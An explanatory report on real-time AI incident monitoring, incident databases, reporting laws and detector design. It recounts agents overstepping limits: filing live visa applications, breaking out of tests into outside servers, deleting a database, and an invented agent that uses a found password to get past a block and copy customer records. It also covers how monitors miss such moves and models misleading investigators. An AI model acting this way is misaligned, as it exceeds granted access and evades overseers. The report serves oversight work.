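# Real-time AI incident monitoring and retrospective documentation: can automated detection prevent harm?

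## What an AI incident is and when it can still be stopped

AI incident monitoring means checking AI systems for events in which they cause harm or come close to it. In May and August 2026, an AI model that the developer Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. It was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic disclosed the episode in October, and Hoefer (2026) recounts it in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

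Most knowledge of AI incidents comes from what people write afterwards, such as database entries, reports to authorities and company disclosures. Developers also run automated checks on their systems, and a check that runs early enough could stop an incident instead of just recording it. How often that is possible depends on what counts as an incident and how long it lasts.

### The basic terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, such as when a legal drafting tool invents a precedent and a lawyer files it in court. Some definitions also include near misses, which are events that could have led to such harm but did not. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a bank employee who steps in when a victim is about to send money to a scammer using a cloned voice.

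Their guide sets the rules for the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of such events, and it separates near harm from non-events by what prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts as near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually does not. An automated monitor that halts its own system in time is probably a built-in safeguard under the guide, so the database will mostly omit its successes but may include its failures. Counting entries is therefore a poor way to measure how often monitoring works.

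Retrospective documentation is a written record of an incident made after it happened. Anthropic's October disclosure and each AIID entry are examples. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write that the database contains over 750 incidents, drawn from more than 3,000 third-party reports.

Live monitoring means checking a system's activity while it runs, or soon enough afterwards to act on the same event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement at AI providers. Classifiers (models that sort text or actions into categories such as harmful and harmless) screen inputs and outputs, and slower, more expensive classifiers then recheck whatever the fast ones flagged. The slower check still counts as live monitoring if its result arrives while someone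 can change the outcome. For agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools, often over many steps), Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* adds that, after detecting a problem, the monitor must either halt the agent or pass the case to a person.

Offline review is a later search of stored logs for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Sidhu and colleagues say that providers do this periodically and that it can find kinds of failure that real-time classifiers miss. A monthly search of stored transcripts, which record a model's outputs, tool use and any written reasoning, could have found the visa applications by looking for forms sent to government addresses.

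A project described as "real time" may still only document incidents after they happen. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a public monitor whose stated goal is to track incidents in real time. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the software works from news articles and runs once a day, on events from one to four days earlier. The monitor therefore documents incidents quickly, but only after journalists have reported them.

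### Whether harm must already have occurred

The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event", so actual harm is not required, but something must have happened. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls this definition "eventy". The database files vulnerabilities that have not led to such an event separately, as "issues".

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system results in actual harm, and calls an event that is only potentially harmful an "AI hazard". The duty to report in *Article 73* of the EU AI Act similarly applies to a "serious incident", one that directly or indirectly leads to harms such as a death or serious damage to property. Sidhu and colleagues interpret this definition as based mainly on realised harm and excluding near misses.

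How the visa applications are classified depends almost entirely on the definition used. According to the public account, nobody suffered a loss, so the filings are at most a hazard under the OECD's definitions and do not appear to be a serious incident under the EU's. An AIID editor might accept them as near harm if the editor thought that the department's handling of the forms had prevented harm.

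A harm-based definition suits statistics and legal duties, where people need to agree on what happened, but it cannot trigger an early alarm. If an operator sets an alert for when an AI incident in the OECD's sense occurs, the alert can never come before the first harm. In practice it will come later still, because the operator's logs hold prompts, outputs and tool calls, while the injury or loss happens elsewhere and takes time to trace back to the system. One of the EU's listed harms, the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, is more closely tied to what the system does, since a breach can be complete at the moment the system acts, but the alert would still come after the breach.

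An early alarm has to respond to something that comes before harm, usually the system's behaviour. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, published voluntary practices that include a definition of this type, together with two security agencies, CISA (cybersecurity and infrastructure) and the NSA (signals intelligence). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's means of oversight. A "control near-miss" stops short of that but makes it a foreseeable or imminent risk. Neither definition requires a victim. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, and a monitor could in principle have classified them that way while the agent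 was still on the State Department's website.

The definition leaves out actions that an attacker induced by planting instructions in what the agent reads, although these can do just as much damage. The word "significant" is also open to interpretation. Any alarm based on conduct will go off for some events that would never have hurt anyone. An operator can reasonably use both kinds of definition, one for alerts and one for counting incidents afterwards.

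### The times that matter

In an invented case, a software update makes an online shop's assistant refuse valid refund claims at about the same rate every day. If nobody noticed, this would go on for 20 days, until the next scheduled update happened to fix it.

| Time | What happens | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The system begins to do what causes the harm | Day 0 |
| First detectable sign | The data would allow a good enough monitor to raise an alert | Day 1, when refusals stand clearly above normal |
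| Detection | An alert reaches someone or something that can act on it | Day 5 |
| Containment | The system can do no further harm in this incident | Day 6, when the shop reverses the update |
| Notice to those affected | The people harmed learn of it | Day 10 |
| Public record | A database, authority or company publishes an account | Day 45 |

The detection delay is the time from the start of an incident to its detection, which was five days here. No monitor that relies on the refusal rate could have detected the incident during the first day, because the data did not yet show anything unusual. A better monitor could have detected it four days earlier.

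The order can change. In the visa case, the first detectable sign came before the act, since the model had to reach the live website before it could submit anything there. Detection sometimes comes after an incident has ended. Notice can come before containment, and may then limit some of the harm, because people who know about a fault can protect themselves.

Real records rarely give all six times. The European Commission's reporting template includes a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it does not formally define them. The end date could be the day the operator fixed the system, the day the harm stopped or the day someone remedied it. According to Atherton and McGregor, the AIID's submission form records when the incident happened and when the source came out, but not when anyone first noticed the incident, so readers often cannot work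 out the detection delay from an entry. The delay can be long. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days.

### Three meanings of "prevent"

People who say that monitoring prevents harm may mean that it stops a harmful act before it happens, limits harm already under way, or keeps the same thing from happening again. Each depends on a different point in an incident's timeline.

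| | Stop the act | Limit harm under way | Prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Yes, if the check comes before the act and can hold it back | Yes, if containment comes before the harm has run its course | Indirectly, through the evidence it saves |
| Offline review | No | Only if the incident is still running when the review takes place | Yes, if someone then changes the system or its monitors |
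| Documentation | No | Rarely, for example when a published warning reaches later targets of a scam | Yes, if developers and operators act on it |

Only the last of these is a stated goal of the AIID, which Paeth and colleagues say is meant to make similar incidents less likely to recur. Sidhu and colleagues state that collecting incident information does not by itself reduce risk. Someone still has to work out what caused an incident and change something as a result.

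They can, for example, change the monitor. According to National Law Review's summary of their practices, the US agencies advise operators to check, before restarting a system, that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. This is probably the most direct way a record of one incident helps to stop the next, but it works only if the record is detailed enough to replay. A full log of the agent's actions may be detailed enough, but a one-paragraph database entry is not.

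### How much harm early detection can prevent

For harm that builds up evenly over time, a simple formula gives the share that an intervention prevents:

share prevented = 1 − (detection delay + response time) / duration

Response time runs from detection to containment. Duration is how long the harm would have continued without intervention. When harm accrues evenly, the fraction already done at containment equals the fraction of the duration that has passed. If the harm ends by itself before containment, the intervention prevents nothing, and the share of harm prevented is zero.

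In the refund case, the delay is 5 days, the response takes 1 day and the duration is 20 days, so the share of harm prevented is 1 − 6/20, or 70%. Detection on day 1, as soon as the sign appeared, would have raised it to 90%. An instant response to the alert on day 5 would have raised it only to 75%. A day saved in detection has the same effect as a day saved in response, but here detection could have been 4 days faster and the response only 1.

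Response time matters more when incidents are short. If the harm would last two hours, an hour between alert and containment lets half of it happen, even when detection is immediate. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. If they do, the human response time in the formula exceeds the incident's duration, and the share of harm prevented is zero however good the monitor is, unless the response is also automatic.

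The assumption that harm is spread evenly over time matters a good deal. Suppose the shop had a backlog of claims, so that half of the wrongful refusals happened on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over the other 19. Containment on day 6 would then prevent about 37% of the harm. If the daily number of wrongful refusals had instead grown steadily from zero, containment on day 6 would prevent 91%.

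Duration is also a guess, because nobody can observe how long the incident would have lasted without the monitor. Assuming that nobody else would have intervened can overstate the monitor's benefit. If customers' complaints would have led the shop to reverse the update on day 10 anyway, the monitor prevented only the harm between day 6 and day 10, which is 20% of the total, not the full 70%.

Under the formula, detection cannot prevent any of the harm from a single irreversible act, because the act's duration is close to zero and any delay reduces the share prevented to zero. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages as irreversible actions. A monitor that flags a wrongful, unrecoverable payment one second after it goes through has a very short detection delay but prevents none of the loss. Only a check before the act can help, where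 the agent proposes the payment and something else decides whether it goes ahead. The bank employee in the voice-cloning case was a check of this kind.

Many incidents consist of several such acts in a row, so a late alert can still prevent some of the harm. An alert raised right after the first visa application, with an immediate halt, could not have recalled that application but would have kept the other 19 from reaching the department. Harm can also come later than the act that makes it possible. If an agent copies a password to an outside server, nobody can undo the copying, but changing the password before anyone uses it may avert most of the damage. A monitor's deadline is therefore the moment the harm is complete, and operators have to work out when that is for each type of action.

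Checking an action before it happens delays harmless actions along with harmful ones, and the decision rests on less evidence because no consequences have appeared yet. Partnership on AI notes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and it recommends matching the strength of the controls to the stakes of an action, how reversible it is, and how much freedom the agent has. By that standard, an agent that can move money needs far more advance checking than one that drafts text in a closed test environment.

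## Recording incidents after they happen

The AIID and the OECD monitor both rely on what others have published, mostly news reports. Editors create the AIID's entries, while software generates the OECD's. Neither organisation sees the logs of the AI systems involved, so an incident enters the record only if somebody notices it and makes it public.

### How an event gets into the AI Incident Database

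An AIID entry takes four steps.

1. Someone submits a public account of an event, usually a news article, through a form on the website. Anyone can do this, and Sidhu and colleagues report that the database ranks its submitters on a leaderboard to encourage more reports.
2. An editor decides whether the account meets the database's definition of an incident or belongs among the separately filed issues.
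3. The editor checks whether the database already has the event. If it does, the article joins that incident as a further report. If not, the editor opens a new incident with its own number, a short description and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and victims.
4. Editors or outside researchers may later add labels from one or more classification schemes.

The grouping in step 3 keeps a famous incident from being counted dozens of times. The 2024 figures from Paeth and colleagues average about four reports per incident. Grouping is harder when the same failure happens again. An editor who accepted the visa applications would have to decide whether to record them as one incident, two (May and August) or 20. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed "variants" as a partial answer in 2022. Variants are further events with the same system,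 the same cause and similar harm, and editors can store them under the first incident. The number of incidents in the database therefore depends partly on editorial choices and on how many people submit articles, so a rise in the count need not mean that AI systems are failing more often.

The AIID's labels are less complete than its entries. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database hosts several classification schemes because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. One scheme, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts incidents by harm and separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, records the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that caused the problem. Annotators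 can seldom determine the technical cause from a news article, so they mark each label in that scheme as "known" or "potential". No scheme covers the whole database, so a count of incidents by cause includes only those that somebody has labelled.

The AIID does not appear to publish the typical time between an incident and its entry in the database. Each step can add to the delay, and the longest wait is often for the first article about the incident.

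### How the OECD monitor builds its records

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers incidents automatically from news articles instead of taking submissions. The articles come from Event Registry, a commercial service that collects news from around the world and groups articles about the same event. Automated classifiers then select the groups that involve AI, mark each as an incident (AI-related harm), a hazard or neither, and add labels such as the industry and the type of harm.

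Automated monitoring gives broad coverage with little effort, but it makes different errors from an editor. It can misclassify an article or count a court ruling two years after an accident as a new event. The monitor's totals are not comparable with the AIID's, because the monitor counts machine-made clusters, while the AIID counts incidents that an editor accepted.

The OECD has automated the reading of news, but nothing in its process monitors AI systems. The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how much this matters. An Anthropic model sent the tip in July, and Hoefer writes that the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The OECD's monitor could have recorded the first news story within days, but that record would still have come about 12 weeks after the tip. Faster news processing would have made almost no difference, because nearly all of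 the delay occurred before there was any news story to process.

### Searching public posts instead of news

Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched posts on the social network X to try to find incidents closer to when they happened (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, *Scheming in the wild*, 2026). They were looking for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's developers or operators want.

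Databases that rely on news have been criticised as incomplete and slow. Journalists favour stories that are novel, emotive or involve measurable harm such as a death, so they are unlikely to cover a coding agent that quietly ignores an instruction. Reports can take days, weeks or months to arrive, and the EU's deadlines for mandatory reports range from 2 to 15 days, but an emergency response may need information within hours or minutes.

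Their pipeline collected posts that mentioned AI, contained either a term related to scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. A cheap language model then removed clearly irrelevant posts but was told to keep borderline ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the rest, including the text in screenshots, and scored the evidence of scheming out of 9. Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same event and dropped cases that came from experiments.

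| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected, October 2025 to March 2026 | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Unique incidents | 698 | 78% |

About one post in 4,900 became an incident. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, which means that scheming is more plausible than a mundane explanation but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the account has credibility problems. Only one scored 8. In that case, an AI agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer maintainer who had rejected its proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. The study's term is "scheming-related" because the count includes misbehaviour that involved no concealment, so it would be wrong to quote the figure as 698 cases of scheming.

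To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of nine language models. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two experts scored 0.70 against each other. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the experts' consensus, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe as exceeding human agreement.

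That comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is. The consensus was usually the average of two ratings, which is less noisy than either rating alone and so easier to agree with. The researchers also used the same 52 posts to choose the best of nine models and to report its score. More importantly, they chose the posts to include every type of behaviour, while in the real stream only one screened post in 200 passed. A model can do well on a balanced set and still produce many false alarms when nearly everything it reads is harmless. The researchers reviewed the highest-scoring and most interesting incidents by hand, so many of the 516 at the bottom probably rest on the model's reading alone. They also acknowledge that some reports may be fake, since anyone can doctor a screenshot, and that their merging of duplicates could make the count slightly too high or too low.

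Like news databases, which miss incidents that journalists find dull, this method has a selection bias. It finds only incidents that a user noticed, thought worth posting and described with the right words. X has many programmers and people interested in AI safety, who are probably quicker than most to see scheming in a puzzling output. And if scheming is covert, users won't notice the most successful cases, so they won't post about them.

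In the study, monthly incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7. More talk about scheming therefore does not explain the whole increase. It could still come from more people running agents, since an agent with access to files can misbehave visibly in more ways than a chatbot can, and the number of posts is not a measure of how many agents were running. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also argue that a system like theirs could pick up signals within minutes, but this claim is less well supported, because their results are counts over five months and do not show how soon an alert about any one incident could have reached someone able to stop it.

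The transcripts record what the AI system actually wrote or did, which news reports do not provide. Collecting them requires no access to private conversations because users chose to publish them.

### Who has to report, to whom and how fast

Laws that require developers to report incidents could fill some of these gaps, since developers hold the logs. The table shows the status of these laws as of December 2026.

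| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | National market surveillance authority | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
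| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, an appropriate authority such as the police | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
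| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, as in California | 72 hours | New York State | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incident or control near-miss | None | Affected parties, NIST and the NSA | Voluntary, published 16 October 2026 |
| White House demand | Incident involving a developer's model | "Immediately" | Federal officials | Announced in October 2026; not a statute |

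The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new, later dates for the high-risk obligations. The postponement left Article 73 in place, but the duty can have little effect while the rules that define and govern high-risk systems are on hold. The most detailed reporting regime on paper is therefore likely to produce few reports before the end of 2027.

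The postponement left in place the separate duty for general-purpose models. This duty applies to the largest models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and so covers much of what Americans call frontier AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach.

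SB 53 applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers that fail to report face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York originally planned to set its reporting thresholds at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final text adopts California's definition. When New York's governor announced the deal on the law in December 2025, the stated deadline was 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The two states will therefore require reports of the same incidents on different deadlines.

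In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticize the RAISE Act for selecting models by the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that an agent's risk depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where it is deployed. If the model is open (anyone can download and run it), the developer may never see the incident. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain, including to the companies that deploy the models.

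All the statutory deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident. This is reasonable, since developers cannot report what they have not noticed, but it means that the deadline never starts if poor monitoring misses an incident. In the case of the false police tip, a 15-day limit would not have started for 72 days. A reporting law depends on detection but gives developers little reason to improve it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports one proposed remedy. OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

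### The federal practices and the White House demand

The October 2026 document from NIST, NSA and CISA is broader than any of the statutes, but it is voluntary. Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision. The document uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes this to an executive order on official language.

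Several of the practices concern the quality of the record. According to National Law Review's summary, developers should keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), intermediate versions of the model, network logs, and actions that safeguards rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. The logs should be time-stamped, tamper-resistant and complete enough for an investigator to reconstruct what the agent did. People should verify the key facts, and developers should cross-check with models from a different family, presumably because a model from the same family may share the blind spots of the one under investigation. A voluntary report should explain why the agent did what it did, as well as which system it compromised.

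Reports under the practices would go first to the people whose systems the agent affected and to any authority legally entitled to them. After that, the agencies invite developers to share incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. A security executive writing in TechRadar objects that the document addresses only the companies running the agents, although about half of the incidents that four leading developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. He advises potential victims to keep their own logs long enough to investigate, because they may learn of an incident late. OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened.

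A week before the practices, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer writes that the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for such reports. "Immediately" is the shortest deadline in the table, but it means little until someone specifies what counts as an incident and when the deadline starts to run. The task force is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), a wider range than the control incidents in the agencies' document.

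### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, California had the only state law in force on frontier AI incidents, and the breach did not trigger it. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Pho (2026), in the site's article *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill.

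The law's definition of a critical safety incident makes Snow's conclusion easy to follow. An event has to fit at least one of four descriptions:

- **Tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.** Nobody reported an injury.
- **Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.** OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but again without a reported injury.
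- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text, which sets the bar at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A California Assembly analysis adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.
- **A model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring.** This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must materially increase catastrophic risk.

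The clause on deception is the only one that requires no injury or damage, and it arguably applied. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but, as KQED puts it, not to break into another company's servers. An evaluation of hacking skill is also not obviously one designed to elicit deception of the developer. But the state would also have needed evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than just getting past its technical barriers, and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. A few weeks after the event, an official could reasonably have concluded that it had not met those conditions.

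So the law worked as written, and it left out a serious intrusion that caused no casualties. It would also have left out the visa applications and the false police tip. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly anonymised figures on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to a California Legislature analysis. Those figures could show almost no incidents for a year in which developers disclosed dozens.

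California later sued OpenAI over the breach. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit in November under a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and for creating a public nuisance, as Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says this is more than the company has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If the number is right, the public record is well short of complete even for the most closely watched developer, and the state learned this through an investigation rather than its reporting law.

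### Do records prevent repeats?

Sean McGregor made the original case for the AI Incident Database (AIID) in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021). He argued that mature industries such as aviation record their failures and use them to improve safety, while AI companies had no shared record and kept repeating one another's mistakes. With a searchable archive, an engineer designing a new product could look up how similar products had gone wrong.

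Some evidence supports him. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer described it on X, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the attention forced Replit to update its agent. The disclosure of the Hugging Face breach had a wider effect. Matias and Zhang report that developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The disclosure apparently gave them a reason to search their own logs and an idea of what to look for. Those incidents had already happened, but a developer that finds an old escape can close the route before another agent uses it.

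Failures have also recurred after being widely publicised. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed precedents that ChatGPT invented. The case made news around the world, but lawyers have continued to file invented precedents. After the Replit episode, coding agents were still getting around guardrails that should have stopped them from deleting files, and users lost important files, according to a study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues. In July 2026 Anthropic said that its models had broken out of test environments and into three outside organisations. In August one of its models in testing was filing visa applications on a live government website.

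It is hard to say how much these repeats count against McGregor's argument. People used AI far more over the same years, so the number of repeats could rise even if each use became safer. A fair test would compare failures per use before and after an incident was recorded, or compare companies that acted on the record with companies that did not, but none of the collections includes the number of uses. Prevented repeats also go unrecorded. The repeats do show that publicity is not enough to prevent further failures, even when the failure is simple and the remedy (checking that a precedent exists) is easy.

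In the visa case, Anthropic did not disclose the May filings until October, so nobody outside the company could have learned from them before the problem recurred in August. The August filings are therefore weak evidence against public records and better evidence for earlier detection.

Sidhu and colleagues also object that collecting incidents teaches nothing by itself, which fits this evidence fairly well. Replit changed its agent because its product had failed in public. To learn from that failure, a competitor would have needed to know why the agent deleted the database, whether its own agent shared the weakness, and how to fix it. News articles rarely include that much detail. McGregor's comparison with aviation is a little misleading here, because airlines rely on more than crash records to learn from crashes. Independent investigators establish the cause, and a regulator can then order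 changes across a whole fleet.

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting with an independent board that would investigate the root causes of significant incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats what happens after a report arrives as a separate design decision. It also lists uses for incident reports besides preventing repeats, such as discovering new risks, testing whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. An archive could be worth keeping for those uses even if it prevented few repeats.

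GovAI makes the most specific proposals, and it uses the Hugging Face breach to argue for them. Voluntary investigations of the breach produced concrete lessons, in its view, but their limited scope left important questions open. The brief recommends that governments:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
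- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- try out safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly from some legal consequences;
- require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Mandatory near-miss reporting would have the largest effect on what enters the record. It would probably have captured the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the earlier escapes from testing, with no need to argue about casualties. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. But if one developer had more than 80 losses of control in testing, a wide definition of a near miss could produce many times that number of reports, and an agency without the staff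 to read them would only be storing them. A narrower trigger, such as any unauthorised contact with a third party's system, would be easier to apply and would still have covered those three cases.

Independent investigation addresses the missing causes more directly. It matters in AI partly because the developer has a stake in the findings, and partly because the system's own account can be unreliable. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method yet exists for minimising this. An investigator who has only the model's explanation may therefore record the wrong cause. Preserved logs help, as do logs from the system the agent acted on, which TechRadar recommends as evidence not written by the agent.

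Candour may be the hardest of these to obtain. A useful report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, but Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. NPR reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI draws in part on the company's own disclosures. A company lawyer who reads the complaint will probably advise disclosing less. A safe harbour would ease worries about legal exposure, but one broad enough to reassure every developer could also shield a company that had ignored known dangers, which is what California accuses OpenAI of doing. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot therefore seems sensible. Protection could cover prompt reports of near misses, where nobody has a loss to recover, and leave injured parties free to sue.

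Even a candid report helps other developers only if it reaches them. According to the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, staff at the Office of Emergency Services may see reports on the internal use of models only if they have a specific need to know. The public gets the anonymised yearly figures. These limits protect trade secrets and keep attack methods from spreading, but they also mean that an engineer at another company could not use such a report to learn which safeguard had failed or to replay the agent's actions against their own monitor.

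## Flagging incidents from a system's behaviour

The company that runs an AI system can look for incidents in the requests that come in, the text the model writes and the tools it uses, without waiting for a news story or a post on X. Detectors range from a one-line rule to a second AI model that reviews everything the first one did.

An invented session shows how they differ. A shop asks an agent to find out why its monthly sales report gives the wrong total. The shop lets the agent use a test copy of the sales data but bars agents from its live customer database.

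1. The agent reads the report's code.
2. It tries to open the live customer database, and a rule blocks the connection.
3. It searches the shared folders and finds a colleague's password in a settings file.
4. It uses the password to open last night's backup, which holds the same customer records.
5. It copies the records into its working folder, finds the error and corrects the total.
6. It tells the user that the report is fixed.

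The user has a working report and no reason to complain, but the agent used a password that nobody gave it, and thousands of customer records are now in a folder where they don't belong.

| Detector | What it reads | What it returns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | One feature of an action, such as an address or an amount | Allow or block | Almost nothing per check |
| Classifier | One request, output or command | A score for each category of harm | One run of a small model per message |
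| Language model as monitor | A few steps, with the agent's written reasoning and its instructions | A judgement with an explanation | One run of a large model per check |
| Check on the whole session | Everything from the first step to the latest | A judgement of where the session is heading | The highest, and it grows with the session's length |

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares an action with a list or a limit, such as forbidden addresses or a maximum payment. It is fast enough to run before every action, and most of the effort goes into writing and updating it. In the shop, a rule stopped step 2 but missed step 4 because nobody had thought to put the backup server on the list.

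Child-safety figures give some idea of how much a list of known material can miss. Anthropic compares the images that users upload with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, and runs a classifier to find material that is not on the list. Between January and June 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US centre that collects them. Of these, 12,614 came from the fingerprints and 2,018 from the classifier, which the list alone would have missed. A list of forbidden actions would probably work less well for agents, because people share the same images repeatedly, while an agent that meets an obstacle may try something new.

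The shop could instead list only what the agent may open, which would also have stopped step 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends this approach for tests of hacking skill, where by default the only outside connection should be to the model itself. But such a rule also blocks every harmless action its author failed to foresee, so it suits a narrow test better than an office assistant with many different tasks.

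### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

Classifiers can recognise reworded harmful requests that a list of forbidden phrases would miss. Anthropic runs them on the inputs and outputs of its generally released models, where they block requests such as those for malware. They work best when the harm is in the words themselves, as with instructions for making a weapon.

In the shop's session, the request and the final message were both harmless, so a classifier that checked only those would have found nothing. A classifier that checked each command would have found somebody opening a backup with a valid password, which administrators do every day. The command was wrong because this agent had no permission to run it, and a monitor can't detect that without information about the limits of the task. Anthropic therefore asks outside organisations that test its models' hacking skills to give their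 monitors the scope of the exercise, including the permitted targets.

### Language models that read actions and reasoning

A language model used as a monitor can read the operator's instructions, the agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes as it works. It can also explain its alert, so the person who receives it doesn't have to start with a raw log. Suppose the shop's agent wrote, before step 4, that the live database was blocked but the backup should have the same records. A monitor that read this would have both the action and the reason for it.

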